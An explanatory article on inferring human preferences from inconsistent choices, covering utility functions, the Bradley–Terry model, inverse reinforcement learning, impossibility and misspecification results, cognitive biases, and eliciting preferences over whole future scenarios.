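# Inferring people's preferences from inconsistent and conflicting choices

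## From a choice to a utility function

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what that person does or says. Economists took it up in the 1930s, and they use it to predict what people will buy and whether a new tax would leave them better or worse off. Computer scientists followed around 2000 because it is often hard to write down what a machine should aim at, and easier to show it people choosing. The result is usually a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. A machine with this rule can search for the action whose outcome has the highest number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this approach as dominant in both the theory and the practice of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to people's values.

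*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts a Danish case in which the method was used to predict the effects of untried taxes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, but the tax had varied too little for past sales to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore inferred Danes' preferences from how they owned and traded cars, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol leaves most citizens better off, raises more revenue and cuts emissions.

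### Rankings and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, so "Ana prefers tea to coffee" states a preference but "Ana likes tea" does not. A preference ranking orders all the options in a set from best to worst, with ties where the person is indifferent. A person's preferences must meet two conditions to form such a ranking.

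Completeness means that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This assumption can fail. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which is different from finding them equally bad.

Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A well-known counterexample lines up a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, yet she may clearly prefer the unsweetened first cup to the very sweet last one. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce in the data on both humans and animals, so transitivity seems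 a fairly good idealisation, at least for simple choices.

For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the person has such a ranking, a standard theorem that the Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* restate. One such function assigns 0 to the worst option, 1 to the next one up, and so on. Only the order of these numbers has meaning. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 represent her preferences, and so do 300, 1 and 0.

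John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles also meet a few further conditions, some utility function ranks every gamble by its probability-weighted average utility. These preferences also determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. For example, if Ana is indifferent between getting coffee for sure and a fair coin toss for tea or water, coffee's utility must be halfway between those of tea and water.

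### Watching people and asking them

Ana's ranking is in her head, but one way for an observer to infer it is to watch what she picks. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone and leaving mental states out of economics. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for Ana if she picked X when Y was also on offer. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. Most of them kept the method but dropped Samuelson's stricter idea that preference is nothing more than choice, partly because choices also depend on beliefs. A student who picks a degree is choosing what she expects it to lead to, and she may be wrong.

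The other way is to ask people what they prefer, which yields stated preferences. Asking can reveal preferences that observing choices cannot, such as the preference for winning a lottery over losing it, since nobody gets to choose the outcome. But people may not answer honestly, and the phrasing of a question can influence the answer, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out. Neither method reveals what the AI Safety Book's *Preferences* calls idealised preferences, the ones a person would hold with perfect information and judgement.

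Both methods also miss most of what people care about. People very strongly prefer air with oxygen to air without it, but nobody has to choose between the two, so no purchase reveals the preference, and ordinary surveys don't cover it. Unstated preferences like this are ones a person has but hasn't expressed, often because everyday choices don't involve them. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, a preference he has never had occasion to act on. He argues that the gap matters more as a machine becomes more capable. A system that can affect almost anything has to account for people's preferences about almost anything, not just which song they want to hear next.

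There are ways to recover some of it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a robot in a room with a breakable vase that nobody has mentioned. Someone has long walked around the vase without breaking it, which is some evidence that she wants it whole. De Font-Reaulx reasons from other preferences. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wants no scorpions either, since scorpions threaten health and almost everyone wants to be healthy. He adds that a bare utility function leaves out the links between preferences that this reasoning needs. It can record that Miriam wants a flu vaccination and that she wants to avoid the flu, but not that she wants the vaccination in order to avoid the flu.

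### The Bradley–Terry model

People also waver. Ana takes tea on most mornings and coffee on some, and a strict ranking has no room for that except as a tie or a contradiction. To learn from wavering choices an observer needs a choice model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce her choices, mistakes included. The one that comes up most often goes back to a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* lists as the original source. In the Bradley–Terry model the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference in their utilities:

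P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose tea's utility is 1 higher than coffee's. Then exp(−1) is 0.368, and 1/1.368 is 0.73, so Ana should take tea 73% of the time. Larger gaps push the rate towards certainty without ever reaching it:

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
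| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

To infer the gap in utility from Ana's choices, an observer runs the formula backwards. If p is the rate at which she picks tea, the gap is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose she picks tea on 73 mornings out of 100. The odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the observer puts tea about 1 above coffee. With only a hundred mornings the estimate is rough, and anything from about 0.6 to 1.5 would be compatible with the count. If she picks tea on all hundred mornings, the formula gives no finite answer. As in the oxygen problem, a choice that always goes the same way shows which option is better but very little about how much better.

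With three or more options, the utility gaps have to add up. If Ana picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over water 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between tea and water must be 2 and she should pick tea over water 88% of the time. If she actually does so 60% of the time, no set of utilities reproduces all three rates, and the observer chooses the set that makes the recorded choices most probable. Developers of AI chatbots do this on a large scale. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to assign scores that tend to be higher for the preferred answers.

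The resulting numbers are easy to over-interpret. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the gaps, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, so *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the zero point by making the scores sum to zero. A gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring option is chosen 73% of the time, so the gap alone can't show whether someone chooses carelessly or cares less about the difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including transitivity, a single number for each option and comparisons that do not affect one another, and notes that real data often violate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the model as a local approximation, not as a claim that human values are numbers on a line. That seems right, since the fitted gaps summarise choice rates and are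 most trustworthy near the comparisons that people actually made.

### From single choices to sequences of actions

Many choices worth learning from come in sequences. A driver crossing a city makes dozens of turns, and no single turn makes sense without the rest of the trip. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, applies the same inversion to sequences by inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function is a utility function that assigns numbers to situations and actions at each step, and these numbers add up over time. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the example is also driving in a city, where an expert supplies routes and the algorithm has to find the rewards that best explain them.

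In one common version, which Rawat and Rust describe, the algorithm starts with a guess at how much weight the driver gives to, say, minutes, tolls and hills. It predicts how a somewhat unpredictable driver with those weights would drive, then adjusts the weights until the average minutes, tolls and hills on the predicted trips match the averages on the real ones.

This is closely related to Bradley–Terry. If the driver turns left at some junction 73% of the time and right otherwise, the logarithm of the odds is again about 1. But here the 1 is the difference in total reward between turning left and turning right, added up to the end of the trip (usually with later rewards counting for a little less). The algorithm still has to divide this difference among the streets, and Rawat and Rust stress that many divisions fit the same driving.

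The method works at scale. An early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. Google Maps later fitted a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report a 16–24% improvement in the quality of its recommended routes. They believe this is the largest published application of the method.

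*What is ambitious value learning?* gives a reason to infer the driver's rewards instead of just copying her. A copy can at best match her, while a system that knows what she wants could find a route she would never have thought of.

### Too many answers, no answer, and wants that collide

Several things can go wrong between a choice and a utility function, and they call for different remedies.

In an example from De Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a supermarket shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label, so his choice fits more than one utility function. Watching him buy the same can every week may not help if he misreads the label every time. Already knowing that he hates anchovies would help. Some outside knowledge of this kind is unavoidable, because preferences cannot be learned from behaviour without assumptions about how rational the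 person is. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* starts from this result.

Some choices fit no utility function. For example, one week coffee costs €1 a packet and tea €2, and a shopper buys two coffees and four teas for €10. She could have bought four coffees and two teas for €8, so she apparently prefers the basket with more tea. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys four coffees and two teas for €10, although the basket with more tea would have cost €8. If she always prefers having more, no single ranking explains both choices, so her preferences are inconsistent. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* sets out economists' general test for such inconsistency, along with Afriat's theorem. By this theorem, some well-behaved utility function can explain a set of purchases exactly when the purchases pass the test.

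Sometimes choices look inconsistent only because of how the observer has described the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were also an orange. She seems to prefer both nothing to an apple and an apple to nothing. The contradiction disappears once the observer counts "the last apple" as a separate option.

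Finally, preferences can be incompatible without being inconsistent. Suppose someone wants to go to a friend's party on Friday and also wants a quiet Friday at home. She can't do both, but if she always picks the party, one utility function can describe her choices. Preferences can also be incompatible between people, as when half of a group planning a holiday want the mountains and half want the sea. Even if each person has a utility function, the group has none until someone decides how much each person's preferences count.

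### The chain from choices to action

A system meant to act on inferred preferences usually depends on four steps, and each has its own way of failing.

1. Collect choices. People may never have faced the options that matter most, as with the oxygen.
2. Assume a choice model. The algorithms by Nielsen and Jensen that the Alignment Forum's *Utility Extraction* describes treat inconsistent choices as random slips, and under that assumption a mistake that someone makes regularly will look like something she wants.
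3. Fit a utility function. It can match every recorded choice and still be wrong about situations unlike the recorded ones.
4. Optimise it. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* warns that an unrestricted search for the future that looks best will tend to find one that is very good at looking good.

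## Telling what people want from the mistakes they make

Tom smokes every evening and says he wants to quit. Either he wants to smoke and misdescribes what he wants, or he wants to quit and keeps failing. An observer who treats mistakes as random slips will conclude that Tom wants to smoke, because random slips wouldn't happen every evening. To do better, the observer needs a more accurate choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer can't infer both the choice model and Tom's preferences from his behaviour without further assumptions.

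### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose, and the moves can be the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer wouldn't tell them anything new.

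Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner leads from the reward function to the behaviour. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward function and always output the behaviour. This planner is silly, but several less silly ones also fit. Here are four explanations of Tom, three of them built from Armstrong and Mindermann's general recipes:

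| Planner | Reward function | What a machine serving this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Tom does, 0 for anything else | Bring him cigarettes |
| Avoids reward: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Tom does, 0 for anything else | Stop him smoking, and also stop him eating breakfast |
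| Indifferent: produces Tom's behaviour whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Sensible: seeks reward, but gives in to cravings | Health counts for more than cigarettes | Help him quit |

All four rows fit everything Tom does. His saying that he wants to quit doesn't show which row is right, since speaking is behaviour too. In the top row, he gets a reward whenever he says it.

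Inverse reinforcement learning already had ambiguities, but they are milder. Doubling every reward is harmless because the ranking stays the same. When several reward functions fit a rational driver's trips through one city, watching her in enough other cities can distinguish between them. Observing Tom in more situations doesn't help, because each row of the table already covers every situation he could be in.

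Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that a machine can reduce its risk only so far by playing safe. Suppose the machine has to choose one of two evenings for Tom, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. At worst, it chooses an evening worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin cuts the expected loss in that case to 1, and no other policy has a better worst case. In general, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

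### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference doesn't rule out the reward-avoiding Tom, even though he looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Tom's behaviour is a million characters long. A planner and a reward function that together reproduce his behaviour can't be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function also computes that behaviour. We can build the reward-seeking Tom by adding a line to the program that gives a reward of 1 to any action matching its output and 0 to any other, and a short loop that picks the action with the highest reward. This explanation is perhaps two hundred characters longer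 than the program, which makes it very close to the shortest possible. The reward-avoiding Tom needs a couple of extra minus signs, and the indifferent Tom needs even less code.

The sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify how far each of Tom's actions falls short of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers influence judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has to specify the size of such effects in every situation. It also has to settle questions on which people disagree. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people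 disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These judgements can't be read off a person's behaviour, so including them makes the explanation longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and they call it a conjecture. The part they did prove already implies that the sensible explanation can be at most a few lines shorter than the silly ones. There is also a separate problem that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse every reward in the sensible explanation and replace the planner with one that reverses rewards before using them, the two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to tell whether Tom wants to be healthy or wants to be ill and is bad at achieving it.

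These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the sensible explanation of Tom, which would make that explanation the simplest. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but a translator can be arbitrarily long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that need only short programs for a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or turning a behaviour into a reward for that behaviour. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. Inventing a special language doesn't look useful to me in practice, since its designer must already know the sensible explanation.

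### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions: beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what counts as roughly rational. "When someone calmly and repeatedly says he wants to quit, the craving is the mistake" is a normative assumption. Most people would accept it, but no record of Tom's evenings implies it. (Armstrong later built a method for combining a person's preferences on assumptions of this kind.)

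Knowing how a person reached a decision may help an observer infer what she wants, as a poker example from the same paper illustrates. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that she is behind. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If an observer could see how Alice reasoned, a step that estimates her chances from the cards would suggest that she wants money, and a step that estimates them from Bob's manner would suggest that she wants to charm him. But the observer would still have to assume that those steps mean what they appear to mean.

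Armstrong and Mindermann also use the planner and the reward function to define manipulation. If an advertising system gets Tom to smoke more, a naive observer concludes that he now likes smoking more. By their definition, the system has overridden Tom's reward function if it has put him in a situation where his behaviour scores badly by that function. An awkward consequence is that, because Tom's behaviour is never perfect, a machine that maximises his reward function can usually gain by taking decisions away from him, even if it has inferred the function correctly.

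### How accurate does the choice model have to be?

Inferring preferences requires assuming a model of how people choose, and that model will be wrong to some degree. This would be tolerable if slightly wrong models gave only slightly wrong reward functions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) first studied the question with an all-or-nothing standard, under which an inferred reward function is either equivalent to the true one or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then allowed for degrees of error.

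Their definition compares the choice model that the observer assumes with the one that actually produces the behaviour. The assumed model is robust to the actual one, within an error of ε, if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever a reward function under the assumed model gives the same behaviour as a reward function under the actual model, the two reward functions are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever two reward functions give the same behaviour under the assumed model, they are also at most ε apart.
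3. The assumed model can explain every behaviour that the actual model can produce.
4. The two models differ.

The core condition, condition 1, guarantees that if an observer finds a reward function that explains the behaviour under the assumed model, that function is close to the true one.

The difference between two reward functions' numbers is a poor measure of how close they are. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers a lot but leaves every ranking the same, while two reward functions with tiny numbers can be almost equal and still rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that depends on how reward functions rank whole ways of behaving. It is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when they are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an error of 0.5 means the inference has revealed almost nothing about what the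 person wants.

Boltzmann rationality, the sequential version of the Bradley–Terry model, uses a single number to set how noisy a person's choices are. An observer can get this number completely wrong and still infer the right ranking, because the mistake scales all the rewards by the same factor.

Errors about patience are another matter. Most methods assume that people value a reward less the later it comes, by a fixed factor per step. Skalse and Abate proved that if this factor is wrong by any amount at all, the standard choice models are not robust for any ε below 0.5. Their explanation uses an environment with three situations, which fits a smoker well. Suppose a woman declines a cigarette every evening, and the observer assumes that tomorrow counts 90% as much as today. Two reward functions explain her equally well:

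- A cigarette is worth −3 tonight and has no effect tomorrow.
- A cigarette is worth +87 tonight and −100 tomorrow. Tomorrow's harm counts as −90 today, so the total is again −3.

If tomorrow really counts 90%, it doesn't matter which of the reward functions the observer picks. But suppose tomorrow counts only 85% for her. The harm in the second reward function then weighs 85 and the total is +2, so smoking is the better choice under this function. The observer may still infer it, because nothing rules it out under the assumed 90%. A smaller error doesn't remove the problem. If the true figure is 89.9%, rewards of +4,497 tonight and −5,000 tomorrow have the same effect.

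A wrong assumption about how actions lead to outcomes causes similar errors. In another of their examples, someone walks on a grid where the floor may be slippery, so that a step to the right lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal chance. The average reward for that step is 1 if every landing earns 1, but also if landing straight right earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. An observer can't tell these two sets of rewards apart on a slippery floor, but on a firm floor a step to the right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

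Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed behaviour itself, and proved that no choice model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards is robust to them. The Bradley–Terry model illustrates part of the reason. If Ana prefers tea to coffee by a utility gap of 0.01, she picks tea 50.25% of the time. If she prefers coffee by the same gap, she still picks tea 49.75% of the time, so reversing her preference barely changes her behaviour.

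These are worst-case results, and a single pair of badly behaved reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. In the smoking example, the smaller error needed stakes fifty times as large, so the two almost cancelled out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer who could rule out such reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true reward function wasn't among them.

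### The case for better models of people

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also found a severe worst case. When actions can vary continuously, for any set of recorded actions there is a possible person who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. But to construct this person, they had to change behaviour at exactly the recorded actions and nowhere else, and real people are unlikely to be biased in that way.

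Their good news needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, the person can't first become less likely to choose something and then more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't turn her towards vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between model and person

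Here the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to rewards. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better choice models are worth developing.

Hong and colleagues tested this in simulations and with people. In small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth more. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred value of the goal was also small.

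In the test with people, ten participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play would therefore infer the wrong position for the pad. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the assumed choice model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. As they did, the error in the pad's inferred position fell smoothly.

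Skalse and Abate (2024) raise three objections to this analysis in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The analysis measures error by the distance between numbers, which can be small even when the rankings are opposite. It assumes that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. It also leaves open whether log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and they warn that anyone who relies on the bound when it doesn't apply could infer something catastrophically wrong without knowing it.

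The two sides seem to contradict each other most directly on patience. Hong and colleagues prove that the damage from an error in the assumed patience is at most proportional to the error's size, while Skalse and Abate prove that any such error can be ruinous. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best. The smoking example works only because two reward functions fit equally well, which this assumption rules out. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the unknown was one number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad, so a large pleasure tonight could not offset a large harm tomorrow. Better choice models should help when an observer already knows the form of what someone wants and needs to fill in a few quantities. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a reward function over everything a person might care about.

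### Biases that leave no trace in choices

Skalse and Abate's troublesome cases can look artificial. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary one. Suppose a diner tries restaurants that serve good meals at different rates. Each evening she imagines a success rate for each restaurant, plausible given her experience, and goes to the one with the highest. Statisticians call this rule Thompson sampling. An observer sees where she eats but not whether the meals are good.

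Suppose instead that she has a fixed bias, so that she recognises a good meal as good 90% of the time but mistakes a bad meal for a good one 30% of the time. A restaurant with 50% good meals then seems to her to have 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60%, and one with 80% seems to have 78%. Biechy and colleagues proved that she makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as an unbiased diner with the same starting beliefs in a town where the true rates are 60% and 78%, however long an observer watches. In simulations, they trained classifiers on 10,000 choice histories of each type, with up to 800 choices per history, and the classifiers identified the biased users with an accuracy of 0.500, no better than guessing. An observer who could also see the quality of the meals learned to tell the two types apart.

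Confirmation bias differs in that it depends on what the person already believes. The surer the diner is that a restaurant is good, the more likely she is to remember a bad meal there as a good one, so she can keep choosing a poor restaurant forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 rounds.

But the same stubbornness can expose her. Suppose the observer can make an option fail every time she picks it. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias, who was already confident in the option, keeps coming back. In simulations, forcing users to keep choosing the failing option separated the two types well after 16 rounds. A gentler method let users choose freely and only interfered when they picked the option. It took 27 rounds, but unbiased users suffered about 10 forced failures instead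 of 16. The results for the two biases are easy to run together, and they are not the same:

| Bias | Watching choices alone | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed misperception | Can never reveal the bias (proved) | No help if the user never takes a failure for a success; otherwise an open question |
| Confirmation bias | Open question | Reveals a strong enough bias in a user who starts out confident (proved) |

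These tests used only simulated users. Biechy and colleagues point out that 16 failures in a row would drive most real people away, and they say fabricated outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They suggest instead running low-stakes tests, with people's consent, that use true counter-evidence. For example, researchers might show Tom an accurate record of how he felt on mornings after he smoked and mornings after he didn't, and see whether his choices change.

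### Putting the mistakes into the model

If some assumptions about mistakes are unavoidable, they may as well be realistic. In an early approach, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences and biases together. They considered people with false beliefs and people who discount the future hyperbolically, which behavioural scientists think describes humans better than discounting by a fixed factor per day.

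Under a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Suppose smoking a cigarette this evening would give Tom a pleasure of 10 at once and a harm of 15 the next day. This evening the pleasure counts as 10 and the harm as 15/2 = 7.5, so he smokes. A week earlier the pleasure counted as 10/8 = 1.25 and the harm as 15/9 = 1.67, so he planned not to. The same reward function explains both the plan and the lapse. If he discounted by a fixed factor per day, the ratio of pleasure to harm would stay the same as the evening approached, so he would not change his mind just because it had arrived.

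To infer preferences from mistakes, an observer lists combinations of preferences and biases, then asks how well each predicts what the person did. Suppose Tom throws away his cigarettes on Sunday, then buys more on Monday and smokes. If he is consistent and enjoys smoking, there might be a 5% chance that he would throw them away and a 90% chance that he would then buy more and smoke, which gives a 4.5% chance of both. If he puts his health first but discounts hyperbolically, each might have a 60% chance, which gives 36% for both. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now favour the second by 8 to 1. People seem to reason similarly when they infer a stranger's preferences from such choices, and explain the choices by systematic errors.

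This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The hypothesis that Tom avoids reward would have predicted Sunday and Monday perfectly. It was excluded only because the observer never put it on the list, and that list is the normative assumption. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour in many similar tasks instead of listing them. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge.

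### When mistakes are informative

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showed, according to Hong and colleagues, that an observer who knows what kind of mistake someone makes can sometimes infer that person's reward function better than if the person made no mistakes. For example, if a perfectly patient person declines a cigarette, the observer learns that the harm outweighs the pleasure. If someone who halves the value of everything that happens tomorrow declines it, the harm must be at least twice the pleasure. The observer learns more from the second refusal, provided they know about the bias. Chan and colleagues also found, as Skalse and Abate note, that the wrong model of the mistake can cause large errors, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

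An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied this problem, which they call choice set misspecification, and according to Skalse and Abate they showed that it can be catastrophic in some cases. Suppose Tom's corner shop always has cigarettes but has nicotine patches on only one evening in four. When both are available, he buys the patches 73% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry model means their utility is 1 higher than that of cigarettes. Over all evenings, he buys patches only 18% of the time. An observer who thinks both were always available will conclude that the utility of cigarettes is 1.5 higher. This gets both the size and the direction of Tom's preference wrong, although he made no mistake beyond the ordinary noise in his choices. More sales data would not correct the error, but checking what the shop had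 in stock each evening would.

### Discounting suspect judgements

The same issues arise when developers train AI chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model with one extra number, β, which multiplies the difference in utility between any two answers. A high β means people reliably choose the better answer. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave each comparison its own β and lowered it where the judgement looked biased.

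A typical case is the Linda problem. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and most of them then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability D that the answer someone chose reflects such a bias, then set

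β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The number θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a judgement with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and hardly counts. Because D refers to the chosen answer, not the question, the judgement of someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps full weight.

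They tested this on a set of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question they made training comparisons in which the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one. A model trained with β fixed at 1 then gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, far below the 42.4% it had managed before this training. With a β for each comparison it reached 67.6%. The advantage held at other mixtures:

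| Biased to correct judgements | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1. Skalse and Abate's result about noise suggests that this is because a single wrong β rescales all the rewards without changing their order. Only a β that varies between comparisons can change which answer ranks highest.

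The gains depended heavily on how well the language model recognised each bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also simulated the biased judgements instead of collecting them from people, and used questions where one answer is better by an agreed standard. There is no such standard for Tom's evening purchases, so a language model that treated them as biased would be applying a normative assumption of its own. Horter and colleagues mention the risk of paternalism.

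### People who are still learning

Some mistakes go away as people learn. A new driver takes bad routes because she doesn't know the city yet, and an observer who assumes she knows it will misread what she wants. Hong and colleagues simulated this in Lunar Lander with players at different stages of training, and the error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank as the players improved.

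In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in general terms, with an observer watching someone who chooses badly at first and improves. They consider two kinds of learner. The first has "no regret", meaning that her average loss compared with the best fixed way of choosing shrinks towards zero. The second settles over time into the best Boltzmann-type noisy behaviour. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

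The driver's later trips are better evidence of what she wants than her early ones, so an observer of such a learner can wait, or give the early trips less weight. Waiting doesn't help with the diner who has a confirmation bias, because her later visits are no better as evidence and she may only become more certain of the wrong restaurant.

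## Asking people to compare whole futures

Watching a driver for longer can show how she weighs minutes against tolls, but not what she thinks about anything that stays the same on every trip. A future scenario describes how events unfold over time, and it can vary those things. An observer can describe two scenarios that differ in whether people have clean air or free elections, and ask which is better, without taking either from anyone.

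Suppose Ana says she wants her town to have clean air, low rents and short journeys to work in thirty years. She then compares two futures that provide all three equally well and in which the same things get built. Residents vote on what to build in one, and an unelected office decides in the other. Ana picks the future with votes. She hadn't mentioned voting because her town has always voted, so none of her everyday choices involved it. A planner who aimed only at her three stated goals could have abolished the votes without counting it as a loss.

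Ana may have chosen the future with votes because she doubts that an unelected office would keep building the same things. If so, she is choosing better buildings rather than the vote itself.

### Choosing what to ask

An observer can't ask about every pair. Ten respects that can each go two ways make 1,024 futures and more than half a million pairs. The usual procedure is therefore a loop:

1. Generate a set of scenarios.
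2. Pick the pair whose answer is likely to be most informative, given what the observer already believes.
3. Ask the person which of the two she prefers.
4. Update the estimate of her utility function.
5. Go back to the start, and stop when further answers hardly change the estimate or she runs out of patience.

Suppose the observer is considering two candidate utility functions for Ana. Both put the value of rents €100 a month lower at 1. Under "results only", voting is worth 0. Under "votes matter", it is worth 2. The observer starts out thinking the candidates equally likely, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that Ana picks the first future in each pair:

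| Pair | Results only | Votes matter | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, or no votes | 50% | 88% | 0.13 bits |
| Votes, or no votes and rents €100 lower | 27% | 73% | 0.16 bits |
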